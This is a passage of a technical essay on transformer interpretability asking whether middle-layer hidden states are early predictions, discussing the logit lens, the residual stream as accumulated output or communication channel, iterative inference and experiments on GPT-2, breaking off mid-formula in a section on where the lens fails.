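# Are a Transformer's Middle Layers Predictions? The Residual Stream as Accumulated Output

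## The claim and its two versions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs for every position a probability for each token that could come next. Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per position, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the model computes its prediction from the last version. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to work out what the intermediate versions represent. One common answer is that they are early drafts of the prediction. This answer has a weak version and a strong version, which differ by a single verb and require quite different evidence.

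### From token to prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was the test case for much of the early work on this question. Its largest version has 48 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers. For one position in a text, the computation goes like this:

1. The model looks up the token in the embedding matrix, a table with one vector for each token of the vocabulary, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. Call the sum $h_0$.
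2. The first layer computes an update $u_1$, a vector of the same length, and adds it: $h_1 = h_0 + u_1$. The next layer does the same to $h_1$, and so on up to the last layer, $L$.
3. The final normalisation rescales $h_L$ so that its entries have a standard spread. GPT-2 uses a formula called LayerNorm for this, and many later models use a simpler one, RMSNorm.
4. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, multiplies the rescaled vector. The result is one score per token. These scores are the logits.
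5. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The output is $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,N(h_L))$, where $N$ is the final normalisation. Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled vector $N(h_L)$ with one row of $W_U$, so a token's logit is higher when the vector points more in the direction of that token's row. With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax would give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

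The vector $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and the sequence of hidden states at one position is the residual stream. Each layer updates the hidden state using attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. The attention heads bring in information from the hidden states at the current and earlier positions in the text, while the MLP uses only the hidden state at the current position. The model's output distribution $p$ is the final prediction.

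The model applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix only to the last hidden state, but an observer can also apply them to the middle ones because all the hidden states have the same length. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) did this with GPT-2, called the method the logit lens, and found that the decoded distributions often made sense well before the last layer.

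Researchers mostly compare such a distribution with the final prediction using the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how much a distribution $q$ differs from a reference distribution $p$, in bits or nats depending on the base of the logarithm. It is zero when the two agree and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ makes likely. It is not a distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the value, and the divergence from A to C can exceed the sum of those from A to B and from B to C. A fall from six bits to three therefore does not mean that the hidden state has moved halfway to the final prediction. When a reader pointed out that the KL divergence is not a distance, nostalgebraist, who had pictured the distributions as travelling along a path towards the output, conceded that the picture was misleading.

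### The 2022 post

*Gears-Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 March 2022, aims to explain briefly the main mental models that interpretability researchers had of transformers. It describes four: two of the residual stream, one of the MLPs and one of attention. All four are theories of what a component does for the whole transformer, and the author expected real transformers to be a messy combination of them.

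In one of the two pictures of the residual stream, output accumulation, every update contributes a part of the final output, and the hidden state after a given layer is the total so far. The author describes the stream at the end of processing as "the accumulation of all the stuff the transformer wants to say."

The reasoning runs backwards from the end. The last hidden state is the prediction, give or take a rescaling and a matrix multiplication. The hidden states before it, the author suggests, are therefore less refined versions of the same thing. That second step goes beyond the arithmetic. A middle hidden state equals the last one minus the updates still to come,

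$$h_l = h_L - (u_{l+1} + \dots + u_L),$$

and the equation puts no limit on how large those updates are or where they point. They could sharpen a draft that is already there, or they could cancel most of $h_l$ and put something else in its place. Whether middle hidden states resemble rough predictions is something to find out by measurement.

The weak claim is that middle hidden states contain the model's nascent predictions, which the author finds "pretty true". The strong claim is that middle hidden states are the model's nascent predictions. The author is more reserved about this, calling it "kind of intuitive". The only evidence offered specifically for it is an experiment on the directions of hidden states in the smallest GPT-2, which the author calls weak evidence. The logit lens is the main support for the overall view.

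On the weak claim, a middle hidden state contains an early prediction alongside an unknown amount of other material. On the strong claim, the hidden state is a prediction, so decoding it into a list of likely next tokens gives a fair description of what the model has computed up to that layer. The weak claim can be true without the strong one, just as a newspaper can contain a weather forecast without being one.

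### Three wordings of the strong claim

Within a few paragraphs the author words the strong claim in three ways. Middle hidden states are the model's "nascent predictions"; they are "distributions over the output vocabulary"; they are "the model's final prediction". These are different claims, and an example from *interpreting GPT* shows it. GPT-2 was reading the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and had got as far as the words "model with 175". Partway up the stack, the logit lens gave "million" as the most likely next token. By the last layer the top token was a comma. (The abstract goes on with "billion".)

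This case supports the claim if it means that middle hidden states are nascent predictions, because "million" is a sensible guess after a number and later layers revised it. The case is evidence against the claim if it means that those states are the final prediction, which was a comma here. It can't test whether they are distributions over the vocabulary, because the logit lens always returns a distribution.

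"Final prediction" is the strongest wording. Read strictly, it would mean that the hidden state after layer 10, for example, already gives the final distribution, so the other 38 layers of GPT-2 could add nothing to the prediction at that position. The author can hardly have meant this, and the experiment behind the wording concerns a weaker claim, that the hidden states of different layers share a direction. "Nascent prediction" is looser and closer to what people who use the logit lens usually mean, but it needs a standard for telling a prediction from an arbitrary set of probabilities. A reasonable standard is that the decoded distribution gives the actual next token more probability than its overall frequency in text would, and that the distribution improves over successive layers.

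The wording about distributions, which looks the most precise, is empty if taken literally, because any vector of the right length yields a distribution over the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector by $W_U$ gives one logit per token, and the softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. Suppose hidden states have two entries and there are three tokens, whose rows in $W_U$ are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. Without the normalisation, a randomly chosen vector such as $(0.3, -1.2)$ gives logits of 0.3, −1.2 and 0.9, and probabilities of about 33%, 7% and 60%. The third token is a clear favourite even though the vector is random. A hidden state from an unrelated model of the same width would also produce a valid distribution.

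A readable word at the top of the list proves little, since some token is always at the top and many tokens are ordinary English words. In the earliest layers of GPT-2, nostalgebraist often found nonsense such as "Garland". Those hidden states were still distributions over the vocabulary in the same sense as the last one.

### Format and content

So the strong claim has to mean more than its most exact-sounding wording, and the extra meaning comes in two parts.

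The format part is that middle hidden states use the same code as the last layer, so the model's own unembedding matrix can be used to decode them correctly. In a thought experiment by nostalgebraist, a network performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector in some arbitrary way. Rotation destroys no information, and the network's outputs are the same as GPT-2's. But multiplying one of its middle hidden states by the unembedding matrix gives gibberish, because the matrix fits only the orientation of the last layer. The early prediction is still there, and someone who knew the rotations could undo them and read it. The format part is therefore false of this network, though the weak claim is as true of it as of GPT-2.

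It matters that the rotation differs from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Because this also rotates the unembedding matrix, the logit lens would return the same tokens. The format part therefore requires only that the middle layers and the last layer use the same code, whichever code that is.

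The content part of the claim is that the prediction is all, or nearly all, that a middle hidden state carries. But the state might also carry other information, such as the token's grammatical role or its place in the sentence. The Transformer's structure also gives a reason to expect more than a prediction. Attention heads at later positions take input from the middle hidden states at this position, so a hidden state can affect the text three sentences later, regardless of what it contributes to the next token.

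Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers, are the standard example. They continue repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" they predict "B". A head in an earlier layer adds to the hidden state at B a record that the previous token was A. When A appears again, a head in a later layer uses this record to find B and copies B into the prediction. The record is used at later positions and doesn't predict what follows B, so the hidden state at B contains more than a prediction of the next token. nostalgebraist expected this, and chose the word "lens" because the method shows some of the information in a hidden state and presumably misses the rest.

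The content part needs careful wording because the logits preserve almost all the information in the hidden state. $W_U$ turns 1,600 numbers into 50,257. If its columns are linearly independent, as one would expect of a matrix with so many more rows than columns, simple algebra recovers the rescaled hidden state from the full list of logits. Other content therefore has to mean differences between hidden states that matter to later layers but hardly change the decoded probabilities, rather than information that leaves no trace in them.

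The hidden state seems to have room for such differences. Elhage and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the unembedding matrices of wide models. A fairly small fraction of the available dimensions accounted for most of the variation. Changing the hidden state in the remaining dimensions has little effect on the logits, so there is spare capacity, though the measurement doesn't show that a trained model uses it.

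Either the format part or the content part can be true without the other. A model might keep an early prediction in a few hundred dimensions, in the format the last layer uses, and use the rest for records like the one in the induction example. The format part would then be true and the content part false. The reverse would hold for a rotated network whose hidden states contained only a prediction. Most uses of the logit lens depend on the format part. Someone who wants to know at which layer a model settles on an answer needs the decoded tokens to be right, but it doesn't matter if the hidden state also contains other material. The content part matters to someone who wants to infer from a topic's absence among the decoded tokens that the model is not representing it.

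### The stream as a communication channel

The rival picture comes from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who describe the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through one linear map and adds its output through another, and layers communicate only in this way. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore use separate subspaces without interfering, and a layer can leave information in a subspace that only a particular later layer reads. The information stays until a component removes it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints of neurons and heads that do this. *Talking Heads*, a later NeurIPS paper, describes an example in two language models, where early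 layers write features into subspaces of very few dimensions and later layers read them to suppress certain items in the context. *Gears-Level Mental Models* argues that the two pictures are compatible, because the information about the output that builds up in the stream is probably among the things components pass to one another. This reconciles the channel picture with the weak claim and leaves the format part open. But the channel picture gives reason to expect the content part to fail, because if components use most of the stream to send each other intermediate results, a middle hidden state carries much more than the prediction.

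### Four questions for the evidence

The versions of the claim predict different results, and four questions are enough to separate them.

| Question | What a yes supports | What a no counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Can some simple decoder find an early prediction in the middle hidden state? | The weak claim | The weak claim, and the strong claim with it |
| Can the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix find it? | The format part | The format part |
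| Is the prediction most of what the hidden state carries? | The content part | The content part |
| Do later layers use it? | The idea that layers build on a draft | The same idea; the bare weak claim survives |

The word "simple" in the top row matters because, with no limit on the decoder, the answer is always yes. The model's remaining layers are themselves a decoder that returns the final prediction without error when given the middle hidden states at every position. A powerful decoder therefore shows what one could compute from a hidden state, but not that the model has already computed it. For this reason, researchers who train decoders for this purpose tend to use only a single matrix and an added constant vector.

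The weak claim also needs a baseline, because the present token alone helps predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding matrix, would at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The weak claim would be false if trained decoders did no better at any middle layer than a decoder that sees only the present token.

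A mismatch between two decoders at the same layer counts against the format part of the claim. If a trained decoder gets a good prediction out of a hidden state, but the model's own matrix gives nonsense or a distribution many bits away, the prediction is there in a different code. If both fail, the result doesn't count against the format part, since there may be no prediction to read. Agreement at layer 46 of 48 is weak evidence for the claim, because the claim is about the middle layers and only two updates remain at that point.

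The content part is the hardest to test, because it is a claim about everything in the vector besides the decoded distribution. One test is to look for two hidden states that decode to nearly the same distribution but lead the model to different outputs, at that position or a later one. Another is to remove the components that fix the decoded distribution and see whether what remains still affects the layers above. Finding such a pair or such an effect would count against the claim, though how strongly depends on the size of the effect, since the claim is qualified by "nearly all".

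Testing whether later layers use an early prediction requires intervention. A researcher can alter the prediction inside a middle hidden state, for example by swapping the component that decodes to "million" for one that decodes to "thousand", and check whether the final prediction changes to match. If it doesn't, the early prediction was a by-product on which nothing depended. A matching change is not enough to show that later layers used the early prediction, because layers only add to the residual stream, so the altered component can reach the unembedding matrix and shift the logits directly. The researcher has to separate this direct effect from the indirect effect through later layers, since only the indirect effect shows that those layers use the early prediction.

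## What the architecture guarantees

A transformer's hidden states are running totals of its layers' outputs, even in an untrained network with random weights, because each layer adds its output to the previous state. This additive structure allows a useful decomposition of the logits. Whether the middle totals look like predictions depends on training, which can make them more or less like predictions in different ways.

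### The logits as a sum

Adding all the updates to the embedding gives the last hidden state:

$$h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L$$

Each update is the sum of one vector from each attention head in the layer and one from the MLP. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so its last hidden state is the sum of 157 vectors (144 from heads, 12 from MLPs, and the embedding), plus some constant bias terms.

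Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part by the matrix and adding the products. If the unembedding matrix acted on $h_L$ directly, every logit would therefore be a sum of 157 numbers, one from each part of $h_L$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits in this form. The methods for attributing a prediction to single heads or neurons are based on it.

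The final normalisation comes in between. LayerNorm computes

$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta,$$

where $\mu(h)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(h)$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so one can fold them into the unembedding matrix. Adding $\beta$ gives each logit a constant. Only the division by $\sigma(h)$ fails to split over a sum. (RMSNorm omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, so the same problem arises.) Write $\tilde w_i$ for token $i$'s row of the unembedding matrix after the folding, and $c_i$ for its constant. The logit is then

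$$z_i = \frac{\tilde w_i \cdot h_0 + \tilde w_i \cdot u_1 + \dots + \tilde w_i \cdot u_L}{\sigma(h_L)} + c_i.$$

This exactly describes a computation that has already run, but it doesn't exactly predict what would happen without one of the terms. Since $\sigma(h_L)$ depends on the whole sum, removing one component changes the scale of all the others. An update can also have almost no direct effect on any logit and still make the model less confident by increasing $\sigma$. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, doubling $\sigma$ makes them 2, 1 and 0 (ignoring the constants), and the top token's probability drops from about 87% to 67%.

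The logit lens has the same complication, because it divides the hidden state after layer $l$ by that state's own $\sigma(h_l)$. Constants aside, it ranks tokens in the same order as the partial sum of the embedding and the first $l$ updates above, but its probabilities can be much more or less concentrated than that partial sum would suggest.

The identity also depends on where the model normalises. Ferrando and colleagues note that early transformers normalised the output of each block, whereas modern ones normalise the input. The older design rescales the running total at every step, while in the newer one each layer normalises only its own copy of the hidden state. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the newer design "more unambiguously iterative" and notes that it is by far the more common.

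### What a running total leaves open

Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that a hidden state is linear in the updates before it, with a weight of 1 on each, but that this is of little help in interpreting the model. Each update depends nonlinearly on the hidden states below it, because of the MLP, the normalisation and the attention to other positions. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state after layer 10, layers 11 to 20 receive different inputs and compute different updates, so the hidden state after layer 20 doesn't simply shift by $v$ or by any simple function of $v$.

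Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is linear in the same sense, because its current state is a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. Nobody would take this as a reason to decode its middle layers with its output matrix. He concludes that the logit lens can't be justified before seeing its results, since that would require the last hidden state to be a linear function of the middle one.

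In a residual network, what an earlier layer adds persists by default, whereas an ordinary network can drop it. But this doesn't make the layer's contribution a prediction, or ensure that the output matrix can decode it.

The toy vocabulary from the previous section makes this concrete, again without normalisation. Its three tokens, A, B and C, have unembedding rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The embedding is $(0.2, 0.1)$. In the direct route, layer 1 adds $(0.5, 0.9)$ and layer 2 adds $(0.1, 1.0)$. In the detour, layer 1 adds $(-0.9, -1.1)$ and layer 2 adds $(1.5, 3.0)$.

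| Hidden state | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1): A 40%, B 36%, C 24% | (0.2, 0.1): A 40%, B 36%, C 24% |
| After layer 1 | (0.7, 1.0): A 41%, B 55%, C 4% | (−0.7, −1.0): A 8%, B 6%, C 86% |
| After layer 2 | (0.8, 2.0): A 23%, B 76%, C 1% | (0.8, 2.0): A 23%, B 76%, C 1% |

Both routes produce the same output, and the sum is exact in each. The logit for B is 0.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.0 on the direct route and 0.1 − 1.1 + 3.0 = 2.0 on the detour. The middle hidden state looks like a draft of the answer on the direct route, but on the detour it decodes with high confidence to C, the token to which the complete model gives the lowest probability. Additivity therefore can't establish the strong claim.

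It can't refute the weak claim either. The detour's middle state is the direct route's middle state with both signs reversed. If layer 1 did this for every input, a decoder that first multiplied by −1 would recover the 55% for B. The early prediction would be present but encoded differently, as in the rotated version of GPT-2.

### Why training may favour a shared code

The architecture permits detours, so something else must explain why the logit lens works on GPT-2. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gives two reasons. The first is the residual connection. A layer that adds nothing passes its input on unchanged, so the code stays the same by default. To rotate a vector by an angle $\theta$, a layer has to add an update $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the vector. A quarter turn would need an update 1.41 times as long as the hidden state just to change the code.

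The second reason is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller updates, and a penalty on squares favours many small steps over a few large ones. In the toy example, the squared lengths of the two updates sum to about 2.1 on the direct route and 13.3 on the detour. For a given total change $d$ over $n$ layers, this sum is smallest when all $n$ steps are equal, which gives $\lVert d\rVert^2/n$. Here that minimum is just under 2.0, so the direct route is close to it. A network that minimised the sum would move in a straight line from the embedding to the last hidden state. Without normalisation, the logits at each middle layer would then be a weighted average of the first and last logits, which would fit the format part of the strong claim very well.

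The argument is suggestive but has gaps. Weight decay penalises large weights, which are only loosely related to the size of an update. Training also minimises prediction error, so a model will still learn a detour if it lowers that error enough. Neither residual connections nor weight decay does much to prevent a slow drift. Forty-five rotations of 2° add up to a quarter turn, but the squared lengths of their updates sum to only about 0.05 times the squared length of the hidden state. A quarter turn in one layer would take 2 times that squared length. Residual connections and weight decay therefore give good reason to expect neighbouring layers to share a code, but much less reason to expect distant layers to.

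nostalgebraist had a different doubt. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its embedding decodes to the present token with near certainty. If change is gradual, the early layers should still look mostly like the input, with a slow handover to the output somewhere in the middle. Instead, the KL divergence from the final prediction fell abruptly after the first layer. He considered whether the present token might survive in another form, as a guess about what usually follows it. He was not convinced, partly because each layer has its own weights and would have to memorise that mapping separately.

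Readers suggested comparing the layers with the input as well, and this comparison showed a much smaller jump after the first layer. The current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and a rare word such as "plasma" stayed much closer to the top. Part of the original jump may come from measuring it with KL divergence. A distribution that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token has a very large KL divergence from the final prediction, and a modest fall in that token's lead removes most of the divergence.

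### One estimate, refined step by step

The idea that successive layers refine a single estimate is older than the transformer. It goes back to *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, in which Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) tried to explain some odd results on image classifiers. Removing a layer from a residual network usually did little harm. This was odd because each layer was usually thought to compute a new, more abstract representation, so removing one should ruin everything above it. Veit and colleagues had found that effect in a 15-layer network without residual connections, where removing any layer raised the error on a ten-class task to about 90%, the level of guessing.

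Greff and colleagues proposed that the layers of a residual network work in groups, which they called stages. The first layer of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the others improve it. They made this precise by requiring each layer's value $a_i^k$ for feature $i$ to be an unbiased estimate of the value $A_i$ on which the stage converges:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

The average is over inputs. Subtracting this equation for one layer from the equation for the next shows that the updates must average zero. A test of the condition used a 50-layer residual network and 5,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The mean error was close to zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage underestimated its features. The spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer within each stage.

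This is weaker evidence than it looks. Updates can average zero over many inputs and still replace the entire hidden state for each one. The spread would also shrink with unrelated random updates if we measure the error against the state at the end of the stage, because fewer updates remain as the stage goes on. Whether updates average zero does matter for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues point out that the logit lens amounts to setting all remaining updates to zero, which is a poor guess if those updates are far from zero on average.

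The theory also applied only within a stage. An image network changes the size of its hidden states between stages, and Greff and colleagues expected a jump to a new kind of feature at each change. A transformer keeps the same size throughout, so it might be one long stage, or it might switch from one kind of feature to another without a change in size to mark the switch.

Pure addition did badly in the paper's language experiment. Greff and colleagues varied the layers that prepare words for a small recurrent language model and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error that is lower for better models. Ordinary layers gave 92.6 and residual layers 91.3, while layers that could also scale down their input before adding to it gave about 79. Greff and colleagues suggest that the task requires replacing some features entirely, depending on others. A transformer has no gate to scale down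 its residual stream, so it has to replace old content by adding the negative of that content.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, tied the idea to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. If $\mathcal{L}(h)$ is the loss one would get by treating $h$ as the last hidden state, a first-order approximation gives

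$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} u_{j+1}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial h$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it encourages each update to have a negative dot product with the gradient, that is, to move the hidden state towards a better prediction. In the toy example with B as the correct token, the gradient at the embedding is about $(0.16, -0.88)$. The cosine between this gradient and the first update is −0.78 on the direct route and +0.65 on the detour, so only the direct route is iterative inference in this sense.

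In the paper's wording, residual connections "encourage" this behaviour, and the derivation proves no more than that. Training lowers the final loss, so one layer can make the decoded prediction worse if a later layer more than makes up for it, as happens on the detour. The approximation is also accurate only when updates are small. On the direct route, it predicts that the first layer will reduce the loss by 0.71, but the actual reduction is 0.43.

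The measurements, on four kinds of residual network trained to classify small images, came out differently for early and late layers:

- The cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, and more so for the higher ones. It stayed negative when the authors attached the classifier directly after each block of the last stage.
- In two of the networks, the first block wrote an update up to twice as long as its input, and removing it was catastrophic. Most of the higher blocks made small changes and were nearly dispensable.
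- With the classifier attached after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually. The last few blocks mainly corrected images that the network had only just got wrong.

Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early blocks build a representation and the later ones refine it. This would support the strong claim only for the upper part of a network. Even there, refinement may not be most of what a block does. For the last block of a 110-layer network, the cosine between the block's update and the gradient was about −0.1. This is well beyond chance for vectors with 4,096 entries, but it means only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

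Belrose and colleagues later applied iterative inference to language models, where researchers have tested it by skipping and swapping layers. The comparison with image networks is limited, because an image classifier makes one prediction per image, while a transformer's hidden states also help determine the predictions at later positions.

### The pull from later positions

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and the total loss is the sum of the losses $\ell_j$ over positions $j$. Imagine that each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The gradient that trains the shared weights is then

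$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ reward position $i$ for predicting its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ reward it for storing information in its hidden states that attention heads at later positions can use, whether or not that information helps with its own prediction. Training therefore directly encourages hidden states that contradict the content part of the strong claim.

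In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measure how strong this push is. They distinguish two ways a hidden state can become useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something for future predictions that is irrelevant to the present one. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to serve later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models by deleting all the terms with $j > i$. A myopic model can still use attention to look back at earlier positions, but training doesn't reward it for preparing features for later ones. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must rely on pre-caching.

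They first built a task that rewards computing values before they are needed. Each position receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch. The right answer is $x_n$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer, so it does better to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where the value isn't needed, and let later positions use it. The ordinary models did this. With the switch on 30% of the time, they reached a loss of 0.003, while myopic models got 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. With the switch on only 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that no later position will need a given sine. The ordinary models still computed it, and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic models.

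The hidden states of these small models also contained more than the answer. After the first layer, a linear decoder could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state at position $n$. The last hidden state still contained that value and many of the earlier inputs, in directions that the output matrix ignores.

The result was different for ordinary text. The smallest GPT-2 architecture was trained from scratch on 4.6 million 64-token sequences from a collection of web search data, and the comparison used cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct token.

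| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Predicts only its own next token, with earlier hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Removing all access to the past raises the loss by 2.05, while myopic training raises it by only 0.12, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context. The third row shows that preparing for future tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the current prediction by only 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model of this size mostly leaves "breadcrumbs", meaning features that it computes for the current prediction and that also happen to help with later ones.

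That result gives some support to the idea that hidden states are mainly about the next token, but not to the part of the strong claim about their content. A feature can help predict the next token without being a prediction. For example, the fact that a word is the subject of its sentence helps predict the next word and also a verb ten words later, but it might barely show in a list of likely next tokens. The experiment shows that storing such features only slightly worsens the present prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the hidden state they take up.

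The result also depends on size and task. Wu and colleagues retrained Pythia language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopic models fell further behind as size increased. Some of the gap may exist because these models started from ordinary pre-trained weights and had to unlearn part of that training. All the sequences were 64 tokens long, so there were few later tokens to prepare for.

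*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed the computation in all layers before the last into a discrete code and estimated how much information that code carries about tokens the model will produce later. On text from a formal grammar, the information faded within a few tokens. On a task that a model can solve by working backwards from the end, it stayed comparatively high for distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next one. This measurement doesn't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, but in either case the middle layers held information about more than the next token.

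## Decoding middle layers with the model's own output matrix

If middle hidden states use the same code as the last layer, the model's own output step should be able to read them. The logit lens tests this directly. For the hidden state after layer $l$ it computes the logits

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,N(h_l),$$

whereas the complete model computes

$$W_U\,N(h_l + u_{l+1} + \dots + u_L).$$

The logit lens treats all later updates as zero and has no parameters beyond the model's own. The tuned lens applies a trained map before the same normalization and output matrix. The Jacobian lens, which *Silent Dissent* (2026) writes as $W_U\,N(J_l h_l)$, instead applies $J_l$, a matrix that represents the layer's average effect on the last hidden state.

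The logit lens isn't trained, so its successes are stronger evidence than its failures. A trained decoder might have learned to predict text by itself, but the lens can't have, so if it returns a sensible continuation from layer 20, both the prediction and its code come from the model. If the layer used an unrelated code, the right token would rank first only by luck, with a chance of roughly one in 50,000 for GPT-2. A failure could mean that the layer holds no prediction yet, or that it holds one in another code. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) also notes that a poor result with the lens doesn't show that the answer is missing from the layer. *Silent Dissent* leaves the last layer out of its comparisons because the lens's result there is the model's output by definition.

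### GPT-2 in 2020

For *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and drew the results as grids, with one column per position and one row for every second layer. One grid showed the top token in each cell, another showed the rank at that layer of the complete model's top token, and a third showed the KL divergence from the final prediction. The rank grid shows near misses that the top-token grid hides, such as when the final token ranks third out of 50,257. The decoder differed slightly from the formula above because it normalised the hidden state without applying the learned scale and shift ($\gamma$ and $\beta$).

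The lens's guesses were usually nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, then better guesses, though some positions skipped a phase. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor", which would complete "autoreceptor", and later settled on the correct "oregressive". At most positions, the leading candidates were in place by the middle layers, but their order and probabilities kept changing.

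Repeated text behaved differently. One test sentence contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began it again, stopping after "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. In another, highly repetitive text, the lower half of the network showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions. Evidently some predictions arrive late instead of building up gradually from an early draft, presumably when an attention head copies the word from its earlier position.

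Nostalgebraist also drew a more speculative conclusion from these grids, that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". On this view, the first layer turns each input token into a guess about the next one, and later layers refine the guesses at all positions using one another. That comes close to the content part of the strong claim, since the hidden states would contain little besides guesses. The main evidence was that the decoded tokens almost never matched the input and that KL divergence fell abruptly after the first layer.

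The later comparison with the input weakened this evidence, because the present token had often left a trace. The strength of the trace depended on context, and it changed very differently across the layers for three commas in the same passage. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later ones can copy them, but he noted that "G" and "PT" survived poorly at their first appearance in the abstract, which doesn't fit this idea. The high rank of "plasma" just after GPT-2 processes it is very unlikely to be a prediction, since few sentences have that word twice in a row. The decoded list at that position mixes predictions of the next token with a trace of the present one.

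The lens's creator, nostalgebraist, cautions that it shows only part of a hidden state. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, adds that later layers may overwrite layer 10's top token and may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) later measured this improvement on many examples in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*. They gave the 48-layer version of GPT-2 330 English idioms without their last word, and at each layer they took the negative log-probability that the lens assigned to the missing word. The median fell at almost every layer, including for idioms that GPT-2 went on to get wrong. By the standard proposed earlier, a nascent prediction should improve over successive layers and should predict the token better than its overall frequency does. These results meet the first condition, but the second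 is less certain for the lowest layers, where much of the output is nonsense.

Easy tokens need separate treatment because the current token alone can be enough to predict them. In Kongmanee's example from a 12-layer GPT-2, the lens's top guess was "in" after "figure" and "of" after "field" in early layers, and it didn't change afterwards. Such guesses are weak evidence about whether the model has started to use the context. On questions that required finding an answer in a set of documents, the right token usually first became the top guess in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long input, the answer became the top guess at a similar depth but took many more layers to settle there.

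### Where the lens fails

GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and got nothing useful from the middle layers. He then kept the last layer as part of the decoder:

$$W_U\,N(h_l + F_L(h_l)),$$

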